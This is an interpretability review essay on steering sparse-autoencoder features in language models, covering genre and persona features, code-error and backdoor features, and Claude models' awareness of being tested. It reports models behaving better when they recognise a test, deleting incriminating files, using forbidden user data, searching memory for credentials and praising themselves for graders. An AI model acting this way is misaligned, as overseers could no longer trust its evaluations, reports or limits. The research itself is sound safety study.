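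Steering also doesn't show whether the feature represents a genre or a character, because GPT-5's descriptions of the steered answers could fit either. It described the answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when OpenAI turned the feature up and as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when OpenAI turned it down. The second description resembles the mystical, poetic prose that other models produced when researchers steered them away from the assistant persona.

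The feature may well represent both a genre and a persona. A web page about removing carpet stains has an implied author who is patient, neutral and keen to help, and chat training could have given the assistant that voice. The genre and the persona would then share one direction, which the model used first for web pages and later for chats.

The distinction would still matter where genre and persona don't coincide, such as when a villain explains clearly how to poison someone or the assistant writes a limerick. A genre feature should be active in the villain's explanation and inactive in the limerick, while a feature for the assistant persona should do the opposite. This would be easy to test, since it only requires reading activations. In other models, a genre feature can certainly fire without the assistant persona. The Llama feature for step-by-step instructions, for example, fires especially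 strongly when a villain gives them.

### Raising and lowering

Turning the restoring features up repairs a misaligned model, but turning them down in the original GPT-4o causes little misalignment. The August appendix says many of them could not cause misalignment this way, and the December post calls their ability to do so limited. The toxic persona and the other features that rose after fine-tuning cause misalignment when turned up and repair it when turned down. OpenAI concludes that these features actively drive misalignment, while the restoring features protect against it.

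Some of this contrast may come from how OpenAI selected the features. It chose one group for how well it restored good behaviour and the other for how strongly it caused bad behaviour, so each group should look best at the task it was chosen for. Wang and colleagues warn about this bias when they compare how well the two groups restore good behaviour, and it applies equally to the contrast described here.

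The scale is another possible cause. OpenAI published the changes in percentage points, which can make a constant shift in log-odds look lopsided, as in the earlier refusal example. If turning a feature up cuts a misaligned model's rate of malicious answers from 60% to 1%, the shift is 5.0 in log-odds. If a healthy model gives a malicious answer once in 10,000 times, turning the feature down by the same amount would raise that rate only to about 1.5%, so a graph would show a large repair and almost no harm.

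If the asymmetry survives both of these objections, there are at least three ways to explain it:

- **Redundancy.** Several features each keep the model helpful, so lowering one of them leaves the others to do the job.
- **A one-way driver.** A strong push towards practical advice displaces malice, but the feature's ordinary activity does nothing to prevent it.
- **A default that others can override.** The explanatory voice is what the model uses when no other persona is active. Lowering it does no harm unless a rival is there to take over.

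Two experiments on the original GPT-4o would separate them. One is to set all the restoring features to zero together. The other is to turn the toxic persona up just enough to produce, say, 10% misalignment, and then set #-1 to zero. Starting from 10% also leaves room for the rate to rise or fall.

| Explanation | All restoring features at zero | Toxic persona partly on, #-1 at zero |
|---|---|---|
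| Redundancy | Misalignment appears | Little change, because the other features remain |
| One-way driver | No misalignment | Little change |
| Default that others can override | No misalignment | Misalignment rises sharply |

The first experiment would need controls for general damage, like those in the experiment with Qwen's recipes.

The third explanation fits the existing evidence best. Lowering #-1 made GPT-4o whimsical rather than malicious, as we would expect if there were no malicious persona ready to replace the assistant. The assistant's voice also seems to survive the bad fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment rate fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, reduced the rate to 0.5%. Such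 quick recovery is easier to explain if the model kept its old default than if it had to learn good behaviour again.

A similar pattern appears in other models. Vetter and colleagues sorted the features that shifted most in four open-weight models after bad-advice fine-tuning. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and assistant identity fell. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default one. If so, training a model to be a harmless pirate should also lower #-1, but nobody seems to have checked this.

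On the evidence so far, #-1 changes style in both directions and reduces misalignment in models that are already misaligned. It is not known whether it also acts as a gate on rival personas. If the third explanation is right, it does, because its level determines how much a partly active villain persona affects the answer.

### A feature for political argument

The "provocative" feature, for another kind of non-fiction, has the opposite effect. It came first in both attribution rankings by Dupre la Tour and Mossing. GPT-5 summarised the texts that activate it most as long-form political argument about policy, government and ideological conflict, with emotionally charged public commentary. Its direction promotes words such as "outrage", "unacceptable", "screaming" and "revolt". Steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary answers, often with violent or extreme rhetoric.

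Steering with this feature raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation of users' beliefs by 40%, the largest increase in each from any feature they tested. They don't say whether these figures are percentage points, but the first almost certainly is, because the model they steered towards misalignment had shown no misaligned behaviour, and a 53% relative increase on zero is zero. The second probably is too, since they measured both effects in the same way.

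The feature therefore seems to make the model both more hostile and more flattering. This may be because partisan columnists attack opponents while assuring readers that they are right to be angry. Readers accept some exaggeration in an opinion column, but the same rhetoric is improper in an assistant's reply to someone who wants advice.

The feature may track anger rather than political writing. Testing it on a dry report about pension reform and a furious column about a football manager would help to distinguish the two. If it fires on the column but not the report, "political argument" is the wrong label and the feature isn't really tracking genre.

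### Legal prose

Feature #-249 (formal documentation) appears to be the only feature for legal text that anyone has steered while measuring norm-relevant behaviour, but the evidence is thin. Its label also covers financial and regulatory jargon, and the words its direction promotes, such as "packages" and "buffering", don't sound legal. OpenAI measured whether steering made a malicious model behave better, but didn't measure its effect on anything lawyers care about, such as citing real cases or qualifying a claim.

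The other evidence on legal features is correlational. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for features that track 26 "factors", fact patterns that help one side in a trade-secret dispute. One factor is that the owner took no security measures, and another is that the defendant got the information by deception. Language models wrote and labelled about 7,900 short passages, and human review of 220 of them matched the labels 98.6% of the time.

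For each factor, the researchers picked the features that best separated passages with and without it, then trained a simple classifier on those features. The table gives the classifiers' average score on new passages, using the middle one of the layers sampled from each model. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
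| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

A single feature from the best of three layers for each factor scored between 0.86 and 1.00. These scores are slightly inflated because Zhang and Ashley chose the layer using the same passages they reported scores on.

A bigger problem is that a classifier based only on words and word pairs also did almost perfectly. The features could be responding to phrases such as "no access controls" without representing anything legal. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature came out best for two legally distinct factors: that someone *could* discover the secret by taking the product apart, and that the defendant did so. That feature seems to track the activity rather than its legal significance.

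These, too, are features for facts rather than for legal prose as a genre. The passages could still help find a legal genre feature, because some present the facts as an excerpt from a complaint and others as a plain business story. A feature that fires on the complaints but not on the stories, whatever the facts, would be a much better candidate than any feature selected by factor.

Zhang and Ashley leave interventions to future work. No one seems to have published an experiment that ablates a feature for contracts or judgments and checks how the model's legal writing changes.

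### Academic prose and citations

The SAE evidence on academic prose is also correlational. Jiang and colleagues hid ten generated texts among 990 documents from the Pile. Some of the ten were conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The SAE features revealed the link between subject and tone, while a language model given the same documents found the planted links only some of the time. Like their test with news paragraphs, this suggests that Llama 3.3 70B represents style at least partly separately from topic.

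The most important norm in academic writing is probably that references should exist. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured this directly by changing the activity of neurons, rather than SAE features, inside a model. They asked nine models for references on 50 computer-science topics and checked 108,000 of them. In Qwen2.5-32B, they then looked for neurons whose activity predicted a mistake in one part of a reference, such as the title or the authors' names. They found 224 neurons for titles and 78 for authors, and scaled each group up or down while the model wrote new references.

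| Change to the neurons | Correct titles | Correct authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 17.5% |
| That field's neurons switched off | 82.8% | 23.7% |
| That field's neurons at four times their strength | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Random neurons switched off | 59.9% | 15.3% |

The improvements are small. Each condition covered about 100 references, so a six-point gain is only about six more correct entries. The large drop in correct titles may be partly general damage, since the same change also cut correct authors to zero and correct years from 48.5% to 10.6%.

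In the same study, the citation style requested, such as APA or IEEE, did not significantly affect how often the models got references wrong. A classifier trained to spot mistakes in one field did little better than chance on the others. A model may therefore have no single signal that a citation is made up. If so, a feature for academic prose is unlikely to control fabricated references by itself, though it could still affect whether the model offers a reference at all.

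### Formality and hedging

Legal and academic writing are both formal, and researchers have steered formality. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) started with words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick", so that a feature could not succeed just by recognising a slang word. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they found ten features that were among the 100 most associated with slang in each of English, Hebrew and Russian.

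They steered the model with the average direction of these features while it completed openings such as "I think that...". GPT-4o-mini rated the results from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal), and its ratings correlated moderately (0.62) with people's. In six languages not used to choose the features, the average rating was 0.548 with the strongest steering toward formal text and 0.245 with the strongest steering toward informal text. Random features didn't produce the same shift.

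Most of the change came in the informal direction, even though the strongest formal push was one and a half times as large. The text was still only in the middle of the scale, so it could have become more formal. Apparently, removing slang isn't enough to produce formal prose. Contracts and research papers have their own conventions, and a model presumably needs other features to produce them.

Hedging is one of those conventions, and the best candidate for a hedging feature is #-135 in OpenAI's list of ten. It is labeled "planning advice", but its direction promotes words such as "reportedly", "allegedly" and "purported", which writers use to avoid vouching for a claim. Steering with it might make GPT-4o hedge more, either everywhere or only where a claim lacks support. The published scores can't show whether this happens, because they measure malice, and adding "allegedly" to a harmless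 answer doesn't change its score.

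## Code and code-comment features

Code is a convenient genre for testing features because anyone can check whether a program works by running it, whereas judging whether a legal brief hedges enough takes a lawyer. Programs also contain comments in ordinary language, which the computer ignores, so a single document offers two kinds of writing to compare.

A feature could respond to code in general, to a property of the code such as a bug, or to the natural language inside the code. Most published experiments concern features that respond to properties of the code.

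### The code error feature

Feature 1M/1013764, from the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, is probably the most thoroughly tested feature that seems tied to a single genre. Templeton and colleagues first tested it on a short Python program for adding two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelt as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, which look very different from Python, but did not fire on "rihgt" in a set of walking directions.

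The feature fires on typos in code and on other errors, such as division by zero and a call to repeat a message minus one times. It also works across an unusually wide range of languages. The syntax features that Templeton and colleagues examined carried over from Python to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

The walking directions are a weaker test of genre than they seem, because people can still follow directions with a misspelt word, while a misspelt variable stops a program. The feature may therefore respond to code that will fail, rather than to mistakes in general. The texts that activate it most, published by Templeton and colleagues, fit this reading. They include functions called "thisFunctionCrashes" and "hahahaICrash", which were clearly meant to fail. Testing a misspelling inside a code comment would help distinguish the two explanations,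 because the program would still run. If the feature fired there, it would be tracking mistakes anywhere in code.

To see whether the feature affects Sonnet's output, the researchers clamped it while the model continued a transcript of a Python session:

| Code in the prompt | Feature set to | What Sonnet wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times its maximum | An invented error message |
| Misspelt variable | −5 times its maximum | The result the code would have given without the bug |
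| Misspelt variable, plus Python's prompt for a new line | −5 times its maximum | The function again, without the bug |

The invented error message was that Python can't add two whole numbers, which is false. The feature apparently made an error message likely whether or not the code contained an error, so within a Python session it seems to drive the model's output. Templeton and colleagues warn that the last result, the rewriting, is sensitive to details of the prompt.

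Each row is a single example with the feature outside its natural range, so we don't know what would happen if the feature were switched off. The researchers also tried a steering vector built from the few examples they had used to find the feature. It didn't steer the model usefully, which is some evidence that the SAE direction matters. They don't report amplifying the feature on prose text, which would show whether its effect is confined to code, as its activity is.

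In the second row, Sonnet gave a result that the program could not produce, but this does not show dishonesty, because the model was predicting a transcript and had no user to mislead. Clamping may also have kept the model's later layers from representing the bug. Something similar happened with feature 1M/697189, which fires on functions that add numbers. When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum and asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. A test of honesty would need to show that the model still represents the bug while telling a user that the code works.

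### Unsafe code and backdoors

Templeton and colleagues looked for an insecure-code feature by training a linear classifier on feature activity over a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. This led them to 1M/570621, the "unsafe code" feature. They clamped it to five times its maximum while Sonnet wrote a C program that copies the text "Hello, World!".

The text has 13 characters, and C marks the end of a string with an extra byte, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Sonnet's code normally reserved the right amount of memory. With the feature clamped, the code reserved only 13 bytes and wrote one byte past the end of them. This is a buffer overflow, a common source of security holes. The code also didn't free the memory afterwards.

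The backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. The researchers found most of their features by running prompts about a concept and seeing which features fired, and they mention no special method for this one. When they clamped it, Sonnet wrote a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, with helpful comments and names such as "socket_backdoor". The result looks more like a tutorial than sabotage, because someone trying to hide a backdoor would be unlikely to label it.

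The unsafe-code feature also responds to general discussion of security vulnerabilities and to pictures of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature also responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery concealing a USB drive. Both features seem to represent broader ideas, such as getting round a safeguard, which take the form of bad code when the model is programming.

The norm of writing secure code makes an exception for textbook examples. A feature that fires on a vulnerability in both a textbook and a customer's software represents the vulnerability, but not whether the norm applies. To determine that, the model also has to represent what the code is for.

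An experimenter could ask a model for the same vulnerable function as a textbook example and as part of a customer's program, first with the unsafe-code feature intact and then with it set to zero. If zeroing the feature removed vulnerabilities from both, the feature would be a driver of vulnerable code. To find the gate, the experimenter would have to look for a second feature that tracks the code's purpose and changes how strongly the first feature affects the output.

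Any such test needs controls for damage, since even GPT-4o's plain fiction features increased flaws in code.

### Security measured over many programs

A much larger test of steering for security used no SAE. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of programs labelled A and B, one vulnerable and one corrected. They recorded the activations for each answer and took the average difference between the secure and insecure choices as a "security" direction, for which fifty pairs were enough.

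They then added or subtracted this direction while six open models completed 91 programming prompts. Unit tests checked whether each program worked, and automatic scanners looked for known weaknesses. The table gives the percentage of working programs that were secure:

| Model | Steered away from security | Unsteered | Steered towards security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.1 | 45.8 | 50.1 |
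| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.8 | 57.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 56.5 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 53.4 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 51.0 | 56.3 | 61.0 |

Steering towards security improved five of the models by 3.5 to 5.4 points and made no clear difference to Llama 3.1. In four models, steering equally hard in the opposite direction made the code less secure. General damage from steering wouldn't depend on its sign, so the direction is probably related to security. The effect is modest, though, and was measured in small models.

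Security was also largely separate from correctness. The researchers built a second direction from working and subtly broken programs. Its cosine similarity with the security direction was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 and 0.09 in Llama 2, but 0.19 to 0.44 in the three models specialised for code. If Sonnet resembles the general-purpose models here, its code error feature has little to do with writing secure code.

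Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models often represent a flaw in code while writing it. In their example, a function hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated method, and the activations at several of its tokens point away from security. Representing a vulnerability evidently isn't enough to prevent it, which is consistent with the representation acting as a label on the input.

### SAE features for correct code

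Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE features in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model short Python problems and looked for features whose activity, just before it began to answer, differed between the problems it solved and those it failed.

One feature predicted failure with an F1 score of 0.821, which they describe as reliable. It isn't, because the model failed about 70% of the problems. Someone who predicted failure every time would be right 70% of the time and miss nothing, for an F1 score of

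$$\frac{2\times 0.70\times 1}{0.70+1}\approx 0.82$$

The feature therefore does no better than flagging all code as buggy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) studies bug detection in another language, but even accurate detection would show only that a feature can be used to label bugs.

Tahimic and Cheng also steered with a feature that was active more often before correct answers. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the right ones. Without steering, the model solves about 299 of every 1,000 problems, so steering would fix about 28 programs and break about 44.

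Removing the feature's direction had a much larger effect. The researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write in that direction, and 83.6% of the previously correct programs failed. Doing the same with a control feature from an early layer broke 19.0%. With the original feature's direction removed, the model often produced a relevant comment with no code after it, or nothing at all.

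Tahimic and Cheng take this as evidence that the model needs the feature to produce code. That is plausible, but if it's true, "correctness" is a doubtful label. The feature's direction mostly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, and each prompt ended with the comment "# Solution:". A model that couldn't switch from comments to code would keep writing comments, as this one did. The feature may be closer to one for being in code or starting to write it.

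A feature of that kind could hardly represent the norm of secure code by itself, since it would be equally active in secure and vulnerable programs. It could still act as a gate that applies the norm only in code. A phrase such as "user input" calls for a safety check in a program but not in a novel, and a code feature might distinguish the two cases. Testing this would require a gentler intervention than the weight edit, which left no program to inspect.

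### Comments and docstrings

Programmers expect comments to be short, plain and true of the code beside them, including docstrings, which are comments in a standard place that describe what a function does. A feature that represented these norms would have to distinguish a sentence in a comment from the same sentence elsewhere. No published SAE study appears to have changed such a feature and measured the result, but other methods offer some clues.

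In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether Java code contained comments. They used three Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and trained separate classifiers for Javadoc (Java's version of docstrings), single-line comments and longer ones. They then shifted the activations so that the classifier labeled uncommented code as commented, or the reverse. Performance at translating, completing and revising code changed by −90% to +67%, depending on the model and task.

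These directions affect how well the models handle code, but the scores don't show whether the models' own comments became less plain or less accurate. The directions also may not be specific to comments. When Imani and colleagues gave the models the same code with ten different tasks, the comment directions were most active for summarising the code and least active for completing it. A summary explains code in words, so the classifiers may partly be detecting explanation.

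Changing the comments themselves has had mixed effects. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) reports that replacing the comments models write while programming with comments of the same form but wrong content did not change the share of programs that passed their tests. Imani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which incorrect comments in the input made models substantially worse at writing tests. Models may treat comments they are given differently from comments they write, or the content may matter more for some tasks than for others.

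A comment can also change what kind of text the model writes. As a baseline for their steering method, Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment stressing security at the top of the file. The share of StarCoder2's programs that worked fell from 73.0% to 19.6%, while the share without known weaknesses rose from 61.3% to 81.7%. The models often wrote only more comments, which count as secure because they don't execute.

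The missing experiment would place the same sentence, such as "The caller has already checked this input", either in a comment above an unfinished function or in the prose of the user's task description. Experimenters would look for a feature that fires on the comment but not on the prose, then have the model finish the function in both cases, with the feature intact and with it set to zero. Code scanners could measure how often the model leaves out a safety check, and readers could rate how plain any new comments are.

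If a sentence discourages safety checks both inside and outside a code comment, and removing the feature weakens that effect only inside the comment, the feature controls how much the model relies on comments. If removing it makes both new comments and prose written under matched instructions chattier, the feature drives a plain style. If neither the model's reliance on comments nor its style changes, that would suggest the feature only labels text as a comment, unless related features were compensating for its removal.

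A supposed comment feature might only detect the "#" symbol, so the experiment would need a condition where "#" starts a heading in an ordinary document. It would also be useful to test the sentence in a commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a saved change, because the message is about code but isn't part of the program.

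## Features for tests and staged scenarios

Vulnerable code is acceptable in a textbook partly because nobody will rely on it, and staged situations have special rules for a similar reason. During a fire drill, the alarm sounds the same as in a real fire and people leave the building, but nobody calls the fire brigade. Statements like "this is a test" and "this scenario is made up" describe a discourse setting because they change which norms apply to the same words.

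Staging can loosen or tighten norms. An actor is allowed to threaten another actor on stage, whereas a learner drives more carefully during a driving test than on other days. A language model might go along with a crime in a scenario if it treats the scenario as a story, but behave especially well if it treats it as an exam. In the exam case, safety tests would make the model look safer than it is.

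### Fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in autumn 2025. The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer partway through post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They then compared an early post-training version with the final model to find the features whose average activation had risen most.

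They did this on several sets of prompts, including honeypots, which are staged scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong. Four of the features that rose seemed related to artificial situations:

| Published label | Text that activates it or words it promotes | Rank among the features that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements, invented terms; "fake", "fraud" | 1st on honeypots and research sabotage, 3rd on financial crimes, 5th on blackmail |
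| Machine-generated text | Boilerplate and nonsense; "lorem" | 1st on blackmail, 8th on research sabotage, 9th on honeypots |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussions of AI safety | 2nd on blackmail, 9th on financial crimes |
| Fictional content and entities | "fictional" | 7th on blackmail |

For the honeypots, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the rise can't be a reaction to the model's own remarks about being tested. Activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. However, Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios very similar to the honeypots, so the model may have learned to recognise that kind of prompt.

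### Inhibiting the features

The researchers tested whether these features affect behavior by inhibiting them, or steering in the opposite direction at every token. They added six more SAE features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four contrastive vectors. A contrastive vector is the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

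| Test | Unsteered model calls it a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting ten random SAE features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots and caused a smaller drop in the model's remarks about being tested. This is good evidence that the effect isn't just from disturbing the model. But the contrastive vectors varied in length, so the random features matched only the SAE features in size. The largest effect was also small, at eight or nine prompts out of 100, and the researchers had tried 14 vectors.

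They repeated the experiment in 50 automated audits, in which another model sets up a scenario and talks to Sonnet 4.5 over several turns. Two vectors, the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Their strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one audit, the model refused to train on user data marked "do not use" when it was unsteered, but used the data when the "fake" feature was inhibited.

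The model mostly misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to treat a made-up scenario more as a test than as a story to act out. In GPT-4o, however, amplifying plain narrative features made answers somewhat more misaligned. The two results are compatible if a model represents "this is a story" separately from "somebody made this up to test me", but nobody has compared the two kinds of feature in one model.

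Even with the vectors inhibited, Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to inhibition and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. The researchers conclude that later training also improved the model's conduct in ways unrelated to recognising tests. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi reaches a similar view because the model also behaved better in situations where it had no way of knowing it was in a test.

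Like other steering, inhibition doesn't show how much a feature matters at its natural strength. To study that, Anthropic took ten responses from the earlier version to each of the 100 honeypots and checked whether the four features' activity predicted good or bad conduct. Among responses that didn't mention a test, it did so only slightly better than chance. However, a feature that is strongly active in every honeypot could matter a lot without predicting differences between responses.

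### What a model says and what its activations show

A model can represent a scenario as a test without saying so. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to delete incriminating files and refused without mentioning a test. After the researchers inhibited a "testing vs. conversation" vector, it deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal, though it is a single example.

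Anthropic measured unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. It used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, though these descriptions can include invented details. After removing audits that openly mentioned evaluation, the researchers found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the remaining turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of awareness, all unspoken.

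In a blackmail test of Claude Opus 4.6, inhibiting the "testing vs. conversation" vector almost eliminated remarks about being tested. But when Anthropic used a similar method to read the model's activations, unspoken awareness remained fairly common. A model that behaves well under inhibition and doesn't mention the test may therefore still represent the scenario as a test.

### Later Claude models

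Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an attempt to make the model less aware of tests by changing its training. Anthropic stopped training on honeypots and removed other material it suspected of increasing this awareness. By the end of training, the model still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but inhibiting its representations of being tested had a noticeably weaker effect on its behavior.

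The table shows what happened in the audits of later models. Strengths are multiples of the average length of the activation vectors at the middle layer.

| Model | What researchers inhibited | Strength | Change in misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | SAE features and contrastive vectors | 0.25, middle layer | Modest rise; random SAE features had similar but weaker effects |
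| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Four contrastive vectors | 0.1, all layers | Moderate rise from one vector; much smaller effects from the others and from controls |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Three contrastive vectors | 0.1, all layers | Moderate rise from all three |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three contrastive vectors | 0.01, all layers | Clear rise from one vector; controls had comparable or smaller effects |

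The effect shrank after Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed modest since. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, most of the increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. On separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Opus 4.6 almost never misbehaved, with or without inhibition.

These results don't form a proper trend, because the vectors, scenarios and steering strengths all changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same weights, describes steering only a tenth as strong as for Mythos Preview. We would expect that change alone to weaken the result. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 significantly more often mentions that it is being tested than earlier models did, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

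Inhibition experiments after Opus 4.5 used only contrastive vectors, although researchers continued to track SAE features during training. In Opus 4.5, a feature for "narrative storytelling prose" had the second-largest rise on both the blackmail test and the framing test. In Opus 4.6, features for AIs in science fiction became less active on such prompts, and Anthropic didn't find a dramatic rise like the one in Sonnet 4.5.

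### Being graded

In a narrower setting, the model expects somebody to grade its work. Anthropic studied this in Mythos 5 with contrastive vectors made from prompts such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and a version that adds that the code will be graded. They inhibited the representation of grading in training environments where the model could easily exploit the grader.

The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, praised its own conduct less, and announced less often that it had followed instructions. Its grades for behaviour also fell. Its approach to the coding tasks mostly stayed the same, so the setting affected how the model presented its work more than the work itself. This is one of the few experiments in which changing a representation of setting changed how much a model hedges.

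Signs of grader awareness were rare in real coding sessions. But when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits declined a lot while grader awareness declined only modestly, so other aspects of the prompts must matter too. The researchers also looked for an SAE feature for grader awareness and didn't find one. They suggest the concept may be too complex for their dictionary, or that their labelling method missed it.

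### Does the setting act as a gate?

In Sonnet 4.5, some of these features appear to affect the model's behavior, since inhibiting them changed it in ways that inhibiting random features did not. If they make the model less likely to misbehave only when a scenario looks staged, inhibiting them should increase misconduct in staged scenarios but not in real use. If they make the model more cautious in general, inhibiting them should increase misconduct in both.

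Inhibition had an effect on the honeypots, which the model usually called a test, but not on the financial crimes prompts, which it called a test only 10% of the time. This difference may be evidence for a gate, but the tests also involve different kinds of wrongdoing. If misconduct was much rarer on the financial crimes prompts to begin with, the same shift in log-odds could still leave its observed rate at zero.

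More importantly, all of these tests are staged, so they can't show what inhibition does in real use. Anthropic already has material for a better experiment. In a separate study of Mythos Preview, its researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session off just before that action and had the model continue. Inhibiting the "fake" and "test" directions in those sessions, and in staged copies of them, would help distinguish a gate from general caution. Raising the features in the real sessions to their usual honeypot level would show whether they alone make the model more careful.

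### Damaged reasoning, or a lost alarm

Inhibition might make a model worse at thinking in general. When Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files, it didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual for the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the inhibition may have degraded its reasoning. However, the model that trained on the forbidden user data stated that it was violating the policy, and Mythos 5 often identified a concern in its reasoning and then ignored it in its final answer. These models could still recognise the problem, though they may have become worse at acting on it.

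Tests of competence also suggest that inhibiting evaluation awareness does not cause general damage to the models. It had no significant effect on how well Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 answered questions about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning. Multiple-choice questions are a limited check, because a model could still answer them while losing track of a long scenario with many emails and tools.

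The features may also mix "fake" with "harmful". The most important Sonnet 4.5 feature promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake", and many honeypots contain actual fraud within the story. Inhibiting the feature might make the model less sensitive to wrongdoing, whether or not it represents the scenario as staged. Anthropic considers such mixing less likely because the features don't seem to encode ethics and the contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. That argument is weaker for a feature that promotes "fraud" than for the fictional-versus-real vector, which also increased concerning behaviour in the audits.

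One feature in Opus 4.5 responds to both pretending and deceiving. It fires on scams and false identities, and makes the words "fake" and "disguise" more likely in the output. Anthropic found that it also fires when a user asks the model to play a customer in harmless call-centre training. Inhibiting it could therefore affect how the model represents both the setting and wrongdoing.

Anthropic found that a feature in Mythos Preview can also act as a warning. The model had been searching a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop and refuse, apparently because the feature carries a negative connotation as well as the idea of risky code. If the "fake or suspicious content" feature works similarly, inhibiting it would remove a warning that the model might also need in real use.

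The contrastive vectors in later experiments have the same problem. The only one with a clear effect in Mythos 5 came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching, so it concerns conduct as well as setting. Anthropic also warns that inhibiting the "testing vs. conversation" vector may make a model friendlier and more conversational, which could by itself make it more willing to go along with a bad request. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also do this with suspicious requests from real users, and the inhibition results would exaggerate how much these tests overstate its caution in real use.
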